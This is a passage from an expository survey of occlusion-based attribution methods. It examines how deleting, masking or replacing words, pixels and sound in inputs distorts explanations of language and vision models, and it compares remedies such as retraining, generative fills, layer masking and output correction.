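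For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", Pastor and colleagues found that silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the correct location by 0.997, which is strong evidence that the model relies on that word. For the action "increase", "up" scored 0.545, but "the" scored 0.260, slightly more than "turn". Since "the" doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower the heat, its score might come from a reaction to the gap, or from the end of "up" running into "the". They also added white noise to the whole command, with every word still present, and the probability of the correct location fell by 0.97 on average. If an auditor had replaced words with noise instead of silence, the attribution could have assigned much of that effect to whichever word was replaced.

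## What do language models respond to when words are removed or replaced?

Deleting a word can change a sentence's meaning or break its grammar, even though text seems easier to occlude than pictures or sound because an analyst can remove a word and close the gap. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, so the deletion adds evidence as well as removing it. Deleting "film" leaves an ungrammatical sentence of a kind that seldom appears in a model's training data.

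### Ways to remove a word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. An analyst can change the input before or after it is turned into embeddings. The table shows the main operations for the word "gorgeous" in "a gorgeous film".

| Operation | What replaces "gorgeous" | How familiar it is |
|---|---|---|
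| Deletion | Nothing; "film" moves up one place | Depends on whether the remaining text makes sense |
| Mask token | A symbol for a hidden word | Familiar to masked-language models only |
| Zero or mean embedding | A list of zeros, or the average of many embeddings | Matches no real word |
| Blocked attention | A position that the other tokens cannot read | Models normally meet it as padding, not in mid-sentence |
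| Substitution | Another word | Natural if the word fits |

Masked-language models such as BERT and RoBERTa are trained to predict hidden words, so they learn to treat the mask token as a sign of a missing word. Autoregressive models, including GPT, Llama and most current chatbots, learn to predict the next token from the earlier ones. They aren't trained to handle gaps, so an analyst who wants a placeholder has to borrow or invent one. *LEX-EC* (2026), an audit of how language models infer personality from writing, uses an underscore, which avoids the associations of a substitute word and keeps apart words that deletion would make adjacent.

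Even a model trained on mask tokens may not respond to them neutrally. Masked diffusion language models generate text by filling in masks step by step, yet *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found that these models are sensitive to how the masks are arranged.

Substitution can suit an autoregressive model if the model supplies the words. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by comparing the probability of the response with its average probability over all possible replacements:

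score = log [ P(response | prompt) / sum over tokens t of P(response | prompt with t) × P(t | rest of prompt) ]

The last factor depends on the words both before and after the gap, so an autoregressive model doesn't output it directly. It can be computed from next-token probabilities using Bayes' rule. A candidate is likely if it is probable given the earlier words and makes the later ones probable. The method is a form of conditional removal, so it too can miss a token that the other words make almost certain.

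### Five operations on BERT and RoBERTa

In 2021, Hase and colleagues compared how five operations for removing tokens affect classifiers' accuracy. They trained ten copies of BERT and ten of RoBERTa, each from a different random seed, on two tasks. SST-2 involves labelling short film-review extracts as positive or negative. SNLI involves deciding whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens with each operation and measured accuracy. Every operation removed the same tokens, so a difference in accuracy must come from the operation.

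The mask token and blocked attention did least harm. The table gives the largest shortfalls they report for the other operations.

| Comparison | Model and task | Largest gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Third-best operation against the best | BERT, SNLI | 1.6 points |
| Third-best operation against the best | RoBERTa, SNLI | 5.5 points |
| Deletion against blocked attention | RoBERTa, SST-2 | 4.7 points |
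| Zero embedding against mask token | BERT, SST-2 | 10.5 points |

The fifth operation, which averaged the classifier's predictions over words proposed by a language model, was regularly more than ten points below the best. This is surprising because it was the only operation that filled the gaps with real words. In theory it should also be the most accurate, since with perfect substitutes and a perfectly calibrated classifier, the average is the best possible guess from the remaining words. The shortfall therefore comes from imperfect substitutes or an imperfect classifier. When 80% of a sentence is missing, the language model has little context for choosing words, and the classifier treats the proposed words as part of the review.

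Accuracy is only an indirect sign of how strange an input is to a model. For example, a mask token that pushed every review slightly towards "positive" would distort all the attributions but change few answers.

### Training on text with missing words

Hase and colleagues also tested counterfactual training, their proposed remedy for social misalignment. Each batch contains every text twice with the same label, once whole and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. The method lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On SNLI, it raised BERT's accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between operations.

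It also changed the scores that researchers use to grade explanations. Two common ones are

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the chosen words kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(chosen words removed)

where f is the probability of the model's original answer. A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues searched for good explanations by trying random sets of words and keeping the best. On SNLI, the sets they found for ordinary models had an average sufficiency of −1.5 percentage points, which means that these fragments left the models slightly more confident than the full text did. After counterfactual training the figure was 15.4. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6.

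Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary models' scores were inflated, because an unfamiliar input can easily push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. That is plausible for the SNLI fragments. But counterfactual training also rewards a model for answering from any clue that remains, so a model trained this way may rely less on each word. The fall in comprehensiveness could reflect this change in reliance, a weaker reaction to missing words, or both.

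### Models that predict the next token

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how unnatural altered text is to an autoregressive model. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, one fine-tuned on the task and the other trained for general instruction following. They altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens in 200 SST-2 sentences, starting with those that an attribution method scored highest. They counted an altered sentence as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution methods.

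| Operation | Off-distribution for the general model | For the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| "Unknown" token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Blocked attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Words from a trained editor | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The mask token was among the worst choices for the general model, although it had been among the best for BERT and RoBERTa. The figure for deletion depended heavily on which words were removed.

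The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign of resilience, but they also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning erased the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect unnatural text. The figures may therefore be low because the fine-tuned model is bad at detecting such text. However, they also found that the ranking of attribution methods was similar under every operation for the fine-tuned model but not for the general one, which favours resilience.

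The editor in the last row is a second language model that fills the gaps. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh give it a wrong answer as a target, and score an attribution higher when the editor has to change fewer words before the classifier gives a different answer. The altered text looks natural, but the new words are chosen to support another label. The score therefore reflects where new words can change the answer, which may differ from where the old words supported the original one.

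### ICE and the random control

A large drop after removing the highest-scored words may only mean that the model does badly whenever words are missing. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares each explanation with 50 random token sets of the same size, a form of matched control.

The experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama-3.2, Llama-3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. The four English tasks were SST-2, IMDB (long film reviews), e-SNLI (SNLI with human explanations added) and AG News (news topics), with 500 texts from each. The explanations scored each token using either the model's attention weights or gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token. For each text, the test kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the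 dataset. The replacement method, called retrieval infill, excluded a list of words that give away the label.

The test first calculates how much of the original answer survives:

retention = [s(altered text) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

where s is the model's score for its original answer. The win rate is the share of random sets that retain less than the explanation does.

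Basu and Chakraborty use the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which the model scores 0.78 for "positive", compared with 0.50 for an empty text. Attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The pair beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. Replacing the other words by infill gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61. The retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. Basu and Chakraborty call the deletion result faithful and the infill result weakly faithful, although 68% is above their own cut-off of 60% for "faithful".

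The test also gives a p-value, the chance that a random set would do as well:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51

With deletion this is (1 + 4) / 51 = 0.098, and with infill it is (1 + 16) / 51 = 0.33. So even a 92% win rate is weak evidence about a single sentence. The published win rates are much more precise because they are averages over hundreds of texts.

Some of the results for attention were:

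| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | With infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1, e-SNLI | 85.2% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, IMDB | 84.6% | 80.5% |

The 44-point drop for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI is exceptional. Across all 28 combinations of model and task, the median gap between the two operations is about 3 points, and 24 of the gaps are 9 points or less. Still, in five combinations the choice of operation determined whether the win rate cleared 55%, the level Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence.

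On short texts, deletion usually gave a higher win rate than infill. On the long IMDB reviews, infill did better for four of the seven models, though only by 1.4 points for Qwen. The authors' explanation is that deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves badly damaged text, while infill preserves its length.

When words were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had a win rate below 50%, meaning the explanation did worse than a random choice. Fourteen of these used gradients, which often gave the highest score to a function word at the start of the sentence, such as "a". Nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%. The 95% intervals reported for other results extend about two to six points each way, so some of these nine could be due to chance. Others are clear failures, such as the 29.5% win rate for gradients in GPT-2 on e-SNLI.

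These failures would be easy to miss without the random control. Basu and Chakraborty also removed steps from the written reasoning of ten larger models. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on commonsense questions, the usual comprehensiveness score was high, at 0.95, but the win rate was only 19%, because removing random steps did at least as much damage in most cases.

### Lost evidence or competing evidence?

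Basu and Chakraborty describe infill as an in-distribution alternative to deletion. Their own example casts doubt on that, since "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". Only the individual tokens come from real reviews, not the sequence. Infill keeps a text's length normal but makes its grammar and meaning worse.

The replacement words can also be evidence for a label. A word such as "tedious" would push the answer towards "negative" even if the model relied on "gorgeous" exactly as the explanation indicated. The list of excluded words is meant to prevent this, and an audit estimated that fewer than 0.2% of texts would still receive a giveaway token from the list. For AG News, however, the list blocked no topic words. No such list can cover the milder associations that most words have, or those that arise only when words are combined.

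Random evidence of this kind affects both the explanation's tokens and the random sets, so it should blur the comparison and pull win rates towards 50%. That fits SST-2, where infill brought most win rates closer to 50%, but not Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, because blurring alone cannot take a win rate from 86.4% to below 50%. With infill, the tokens that attention selected were systematically worse than random ones at preserving the answer.

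This seems to come from something about how Llama-3.2 combines its attended tokens with foreign words, though the experiment doesn't show what. Foreign words in one sentence of a pair can create a mismatch with the other, but the other six models faced the same mismatches, and their win rates changed by 11 points at most. The win rate for gradient explanations of Llama-3.2 also hardly changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%.

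Infill is therefore not a better test of reliance in general, though it is probably fairer for long reviews, where deletion changes the length drastically. For short texts, deletion has the advantage of adding no new words. Basu and Chakraborty sensibly recommend reporting both results and treating disagreement between them as real uncertainty. Agreement, as for Qwen on e-SNLI, is reassuring but not conclusive, because both methods remove 80% of the original text and may share a bias. Both also leave the model unchanged, whereas F-Fidelity fine-tunes it on altered inputs.

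Placeholders did much worse than either operation. For GPT-2 on SST-2, attention's win rate was about 60% with deletion and 13% with "unknown" or padding tokens. Basu and Chakraborty say that masking makes the outputs of autoregressive models degenerate. But pure noise would give a win rate near 50%, not 13%, so GPT-2 seems to respond to the placeholders in some regular way.

### How many words remain

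Comparing an attribution method with random scores is fair only if both keep the same amount of text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a popular test does not ensure this. The test treats each word's attribution score as the probability of keeping that word and sets the embeddings of dropped words to zero, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1, random scores kept an average of 80 words, compared with 8 to 21 for six established methods, and the random scores beat all six on sufficiency.

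Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a set value. On SST-2 with Llama, most methods then beat random scores only when at least half of the words remain. Huang and Chan leave open whether the attributions rank the words badly or zeroing most of the embeddings damages the text so much that it hardly matters which words remain. They also accept that their altered inputs may still differ from natural text. Basu and Chakraborty keep only 20% of the tokens, well below half, but they delete the rest, which may do less damage than zeroing embeddings.

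### Passages, sound and video

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the damage most clearly, in a check on models that accept text, images, sound and video. The check keeps a model's own answer fixed, hides part of the input and records how far the average log-probability of the answer's tokens falls, in nats. A fall of 1 nat means each token becomes about 2.7 times less probable on average.

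Yan and colleagues' document questions come with 15 passages and images. Replacing one random passage with the same number of blank tokens lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.03 nats per token, which makes its tokens about 3% less probable. Replacing every token of the passage with the same mean embedding lowered it by 1.70 nats, whichever passage it was, making the answer's tokens about 5.5 times less probable. Hiding the passage that mattered most according to their method lowered it by 0.31 nats with blank tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. An auditor who used mean embeddings would therefore have seen a far larger effect from an arbitrary passage than blank tokens showed for the most important one. A passage made of one repeated average vector doesn't resemble any text, so Yan and colleagues rejected this fill for documents.

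The usual fills are silence at the clip's own noise level for sound and black frames for video. The mean embedding gave similar results here. Lift is the drop from hiding the most important parts minus the drop from hiding the same number of random parts. The table shows the lift in nats per token with 20% of the clip hidden.

| Model | Input | Silence or black frames | Mean embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
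| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Audio | 0.069 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Video | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Audio | 0.143 | 0.138 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Video | 0.027 | 0.028 |

The close match doesn't prove that either fill is harmless, because the lift subtracts whatever damage a fill does to random parts. Two fills could do very different amounts of damage and still give the same lift. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the most important fifth of an audio clip caused a drop of 0.144 nats, and hiding a random fifth caused a drop of 0.075 nats. About half of the raw drop would have occurred wherever the silence fell. Random seconds also contain useful sound, so not all of that half is a reaction to the silence.

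### Deletion in larger models

Occlusion scores can change even when the removed words and the answer stay the same. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, masked words in multiple-choice questions and made trivial changes to the surrounding template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". They tested 50 open models and measured interactions, the effects that words have only in combination. For two words a and b, the interaction is

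f(both kept) − f(only a kept) − f(only b kept) + f(neither kept)

An interaction counted as unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In the examined cases where the model's answer did not change, 60–80% of the important interactions were unstable.

Interactions among many words were the least stable, perhaps partly because they combine more outputs. An interaction among k words combines 2ᵏ outputs, so if each output has an independent error of the same size, the total error is 2^(k/2) times as large. That is twice the error for two words and almost six times for five. Simple deletion scores combine only two outputs and should be steadier, but wording can still affect them. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests of GPT-2 on SST-2, attention's win rate fell from 72.7% to 43.4% when a shorter prompt replaced the standard one.

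Another way to judge deletion scores is to see whether different models agree on them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. They deleted one sentence at a time from 3,270 BoolQ prompts and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer. They measured agreement between two models by r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's explains.

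For the median pair of models, r² was 0.72 for answers, 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Repeating the measurements gave an r² of at least 0.91 for sentences, so random variation cannot account for most of the disagreement. Part of the gap between answers and deletions is an artefact, because two models that are usually right will agree on answers just by separating true statements from false ones. Among questions that both models answered correctly, they agreed more about the deletions (0.51–0.56) than about confidence in the answer (0.20–0.21).

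Two models can rely on different sentences, so disagreement between them doesn't show that the scores are wrong. Agreement is more informative, because a reaction peculiar to one model is unlikely to recur in another. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence gave Qwen's answer the strongest support, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for picking the sentence by word overlap. On the remaining prompts it was right 47% of the time. Large deletion effects seem to reflect the evidence in the passage fairly often, although models trained in similar ways could share a reaction to missing text.

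These measurements require the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, and not every company provides them. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose interfaces don't give users log-probabilities. An auditor can still delete text from such a model's prompt and count how often the answer changes, but detecting a small effect that way takes many queries.

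## Do realistic fills, retraining or output correction solve the problem?

Researchers have tried to make models react less to occlusion by changing the fill, the model's training, the way the network processes a gap, or the output. Most of these methods make models behave more sensibly on altered inputs, but each one also changes what the score measures.

### Plausible replacements

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, treat a covered region as unknown. The output without it is then an average over everything the region might have contained, given the rest of the picture:

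f(x without r) = average of f(x with r replaced by r′), where r′ follows p(r′ | rest of x)

This is the same conditional removal that appears in the dispute over Shapley values. Nobody knows the exact conditional distribution for images, so Chang and colleagues approximate it with a generator, a network that fills in the missing part of a picture from its surroundings. An analyst can then ask which region, "when replaced by plausible alternative values", would change the classifier's output most, rather than how the classifier responds to the unnatural images that ordinary fills produce.

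Their method, FIDO, searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence high while the generator repaints everything else. They also searched for a small region whose replacement lowers the classifier's score, but this produced more artefacts, especially with the average colour as the fill. They suspect that many small changes can raise the probability of one of the 999 other classes, so a search for the largest drop tends to find the classifier's weaknesses.

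On 1,971 ImageNet images, FIDO's maps had the smallest share of their area outside the object's bounding box when the strongest generator supplied the fill. Chang and colleagues count the area outside the box as artefact, which is reasonable if the classifier uses only the object. But if a classifier recognises ducks partly by the water, a correct map would highlight water outside the box, and this measure would count it as artefact.

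In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen put a similar generator into three existing methods, including LIME and the sliding grey patch. In one of their motivating examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these scores would mean the background matters more than the car. The drop was smaller when the generator filled in the background, but this doesn't show that the classifier ignores backgrounds, because the fill was itself a plausible background.

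They also covered the bird in each of 1,000 pictures and recorded how often a classifier still named the species.

| Fill in place of the bird | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original picture) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurred objects remain three times as recognisable as repainted ones, but greyed-out objects are only 1.5 times as recognisable, although Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that the ratio is three for both. Noise gave the lowest accuracy of all, but it may also disrupt the classifier, so low accuracy doesn't show that an object was removed cleanly. The 8.9% accuracy that remained after repainting could come from reliance on habitat, since some species appear mostly on water or in reeds.

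The same generator failed when Agarwal and Nguyen used it to repaint the background around a bird. It pasted feathers and beaks into the scenery because it was trained to fill holes from their surroundings, not to generate surroundings for an object. LIME and SHAP cover large parts of a picture at once, so they need both kinds of completion. If the generator copies a beak into the background, the visible bird gets credit for evidence that the generator added.

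A generator can also put back what the analyst removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which a generator may redraw because a snout is most likely to be there. A classifier that relies entirely on snouts would then show no drop, just as natural fills hid the stamp in the hospital archive. Using a single completion instead of averaging over many makes this worse. Suppose 70% of plausible completions include a snout, and the classifier outputs 0.9 with one and 0.2 without. The average output is 0.69, so the snout's score is 0.9 − 0.69 = 0.21. If the software returns only the most likely completion, the score is zero.

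For text, the average runs over words. Sridhar and colleagues list Kim, Yi and colleagues' *Interpretation of NLP Models Through Input Marginalization* (2020) among the methods that average a model's outputs over plausible replacements. In general form, the score is

score of a word = f(x) − sum over words w of p(w | rest of x) × f(x with w)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive with "gorgeous", 0.90 with "good" and 0.10 with "bad". If a language model fills that position with "good" and "bad" equally often, the average probability is 0.50 and "gorgeous" scores 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. If it fills the position with "good" nine times out of ten and "bad" otherwise, the average is 0.82 and the score falls to 0.13. The score changes even though the classifier doesn't, because it measures the word's effect relative to the language model's replacements.

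Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, object that a generated picture can look natural to a person and still be unlike the training data. They keep the ordinary fills and multiply each output by an "inlier score" for the altered picture:

inlier score = [h(altered) − h(all grey)] / [h(original) − h(all grey)]

Here h is the picture's similarity to the class it most resembles, measured from a network's internal features, and the score stays between 0 and 1. In a method such as RISE, which averages over many masks, multiplying the output by the score gives strange pictures less influence. In a plain subtraction, it would give them more. If the original output is 0.9, the altered output is 0.6 and the inlier score is 0.5, the adjusted output is 0.3, so the drop doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The score also doesn't separate unnatural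 pictures from natural ones that lack a recognisable object. Removing the only recognisable object from a street scene lowers h even if what remains is an ordinary street.

### Retraining on altered inputs

Hooker and colleagues keep the altered inputs unnatural but make them familiar to the network by training it on them. Their benchmark, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), takes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest in each training and test picture, replaces them with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. ROAR rates a method higher the more the new network's accuracy falls. They tested 18 methods on three sets of photographs, both removing the top-scored pixels and keeping only those. With five networks for each altered dataset, this required 2,700 training runs.

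Three well-known methods, including integrated gradients, did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps by squaring them or taking their variance did far better.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace part of this failure to the test itself. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores, so those with negative scores stay. If grey fur is evidence for "husky" but stronger evidence for "wolf", it gets a negative score for "husky" and stays in the picture, where a new network can learn from it. When Cai and colleagues ranked integrated-gradients scores by size, ignoring the sign, and removed the top 90% of features, accuracy after retraining was 6% lower than after random removal. This fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring the scores, which discards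 the sign, moved the same three methods from worse than random to slightly better.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests the wrong model. Balasubramanian and Feizi call the retrained network "only a surrogate", and Hooker and colleagues concede that it isn't the network that produced the scores. Hooker and colleagues reply that average colour is an uninformative fill only for a network that has learned to treat it that way, so without retraining the result depends on behaviour that no training example shaped. They add that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too.

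The reply gives a good reason to distrust the original network's raw drop in accuracy, but the new network's drop doesn't show what the original relied on. The removed pixels may include useful features that the original never learned. The opposite error is more serious for an auditor. As in the hospital archive, a new network can switch to another feature and lose no accuracy, so a correct attribution fails the test. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains after the top-ranked pixels are removed. That can help a researcher compare methods across a whole dataset, but it doesn't explain why one model gave one answer, which is what an auditor needs to know.

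### Lighter training

Later methods stay closer to the original model. Cai and colleagues keep the highest-scored pixels instead of removing them, freeze the network's hidden layers and retrain only the final one. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this takes a hundredth of the time of full retraining. However, the new final layer may use different features from the original. If the hidden layers detect both the mass and the stamp, but the original final layer used only the stamp, the new one can learn to use the mass instead, and an attribution that wrongly marks the mass would still pass.

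*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts removed. Because these masks don't depend on any attribution, the model can't learn to infer the label from a mask's shape, a known leak in ROAR. Rong and colleagues' noisy fill also reduces that leak, but *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this fill works only for images.

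In the test itself, Zheng and colleagues remove a random share of the parts that an attribution marks as important, and never more of the input than the model met in fine-tuning:

share of marked parts removed = min(α, βN / s)

Here N is the number of parts in the input, s is the number marked, α is the share of the marked parts the analyst wants to remove, and β is the largest share of the input missing during fine-tuning. If 98 of a picture's 196 patches are marked and β = 0.1, then βN/s = 19.6 / 98 = 0.2. The test would remove only a fifth of the marked patches, about 19, even if the analyst wanted to remove half.

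To check the method, they made five worse versions of an attribution by adding increasing amounts of noise, so they knew the correct order of all six. The table shows the rank correlation between that order and the order each test produced when it removed the most important parts. A value of −1 means the test recovered the order exactly, and +1 means it reversed the order.

| Pictures and attribution method | Remove all marked parts | ROAR | Remove a random share | F-Fidelity |
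|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In one case, ROAR ranked the six versions in almost the reverse of the correct order. F-Fidelity did best overall, but the test in the fourth column, which leaves the model unchanged, matched it in three of the four rows. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing less of the input, which an auditor can do without any training. For a small recurrent network on film reviews, even removing all the marked words recovered the correct order.

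These results show that F-Fidelity detects added noise, but not that the original attribution was right, since noise should worsen any attribution that starts out better than random. The fine-tuned network is also still a substitute for the network being audited, and it may use different features even if the two agree on nearly every natural input, like the two income models of Frye and colleagues.

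The objection no longer applies if the developer deploys the fine-tuned model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes this for RoBERTa. Its fine-tuning includes masked tokens, much like Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training, and did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. The training may change which words the model relies on, but an audit then describes the model that people use. However, this decision belongs to the developer, and an outside auditor has to work with the model as it is.

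### Masking inside the network

Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking, like the token dropping in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, changes neither the weights nor the picture.

At each layer, the strip of averaged values around the edge of the gap is as wide as the filter. A second grid records which positions are visible, and an output counts as visible if any of the filter's inputs was. Near its end, a network like ResNet-50 averages each feature over the whole grid. Layer masking divides this average by the share of the grid that is visible. If a feature has strength 2 throughout the visible half of a picture and 0 elsewhere, the plain average is 1, and dividing by 0.5 gives 2 again.

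When nothing is masked, these steps cancel out and the calculation is exactly the same as in the original network, which no retraining method can guarantee.

With a random half of the patches masked, ResNet-50 still labelled more than 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Its predictions were also much less concentrated in a few classes than with black patches. The entropy of the predicted classes, averaged over all levels of masking, was 5.65 rather than 2.57.

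The best evidence for layer masking comes from LIME. Balasubramanian and Feizi made LIME maps of 512 pictures with each kind of masking, covered the 20 highest-scored patches with grey and measured the network's accuracy. Lower accuracy means a better map. Accuracy was 0.701 for maps made with black patches, 0.609 for grey and 0.334 for layer masking. Covering the patches with grey should have favoured the maps made with grey, so the usual circularity can't explain the result. The layer-masking maps also matched the outline of the object better (0.250 against 0.078 for grey, where 1 is a perfect match), but this measure has the same weakness as Chang and colleagues' boxes.

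Layer masking tests how the network, with its original weights, responds to the visible part of an image alone. The later layers still receive unfamiliar inputs, because the padding contains averages that no photograph produced and the network was not trained on gaps of this kind. The method also requires access to every layer, which outside auditors seldom have.

### Correcting the output

Sridhar and colleagues ask whether so much work is necessary. Their method, MCal, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, leaves the model alone and corrects its outputs. Their measure of missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class frequencies on altered and on clean inputs:

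missingness bias = sum over classes c of q′(c) × ln[ q′(c) / q(c) ]

where q′(c) is the share of altered inputs that the model puts in class c, and q(c) is the share of clean ones. If a model calls half of the clean scans healthy but 90% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

Their leading example is a vision transformer that detects brain tumours. It gives the right answer on a clean scan and when black patches hide part of the relevant area. When the patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour in view, it changes its answer to "healthy".

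MCal takes the model's logits z, the raw scores for each class before they become probabilities, and applies an affine map:

R(z) = Wz + b

For m classes, W is an m × m grid of numbers and b is a list of m. With the four classes in the brain scans, that makes 20 numbers to learn. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it would be about a million, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that the map may then overfit unless the analyst simplifies it. The software chooses W and b to minimise

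loss = average of CrossEntropy[ R(f(x′)), class predicted for x ]

over pairs of a clean input x and an altered copy x′. The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the corrected probability for the class that the model predicted on the clean input. This loss is convex in W and b, so it has no false minimum where training could get stuck, and a fit takes about five seconds. Sridhar and colleagues present convexity as a guarantee of quality. It guarantees the best affine map for this loss, which is useful only if the loss rewards the right thing.

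The tests of MCal used three kinds of medical data: scans and tissue images with a vision transformer, exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B, and tables with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. "Built-in support" means masked attention for the transformers and a native missing value for XGBoost. All figures are KL divergences, so lower is better.

| Data | No correction | Built-in support | Retraining | MCal |
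|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.022 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet table | 0.117 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer table | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
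| Fetal heart-rate table | 0.106 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal beat retraining on seven of the eight datasets, but the comparison favoured MCal because Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate map for each share of missing features, whereas one retrained model had to handle every share. A single map for all shares usually did worse than retraining. The poor results for built-in support are surprising, given that token dropping worked well on ImageNet. They may partly reflect the measure, which also counts a proper response to lost evidence as bias.

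*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows that models' predicted probabilities become unreliable on altered inputs and that this harms explanations. Its method, ReCalX, corrects outputs by recalibrating these probabilities. According to Sridhar and colleagues, ReCalX addresses a model's confidence but not its skew towards particular classes.

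### Can a correction hide reliance?

MCal's loss uses the clean prediction as its target, whatever the mask covers. The model should give the same answer when the mask covers a corner of the skull, but when the mask covers the whole tumour, a model that relies on the tumour should change its answer, and the loss penalises that change.

Suppose 80% of a hospital's scans show a tumour, and a model outputs "tumour" with probability 1 if one is visible and 0 otherwise. Black patches don't otherwise affect it. Random masks then hide half of the tumours. The model outputs "tumour" for 40% of the scans and "healthy" for 60%, and two-thirds of the "healthy" group have a hidden tumour.

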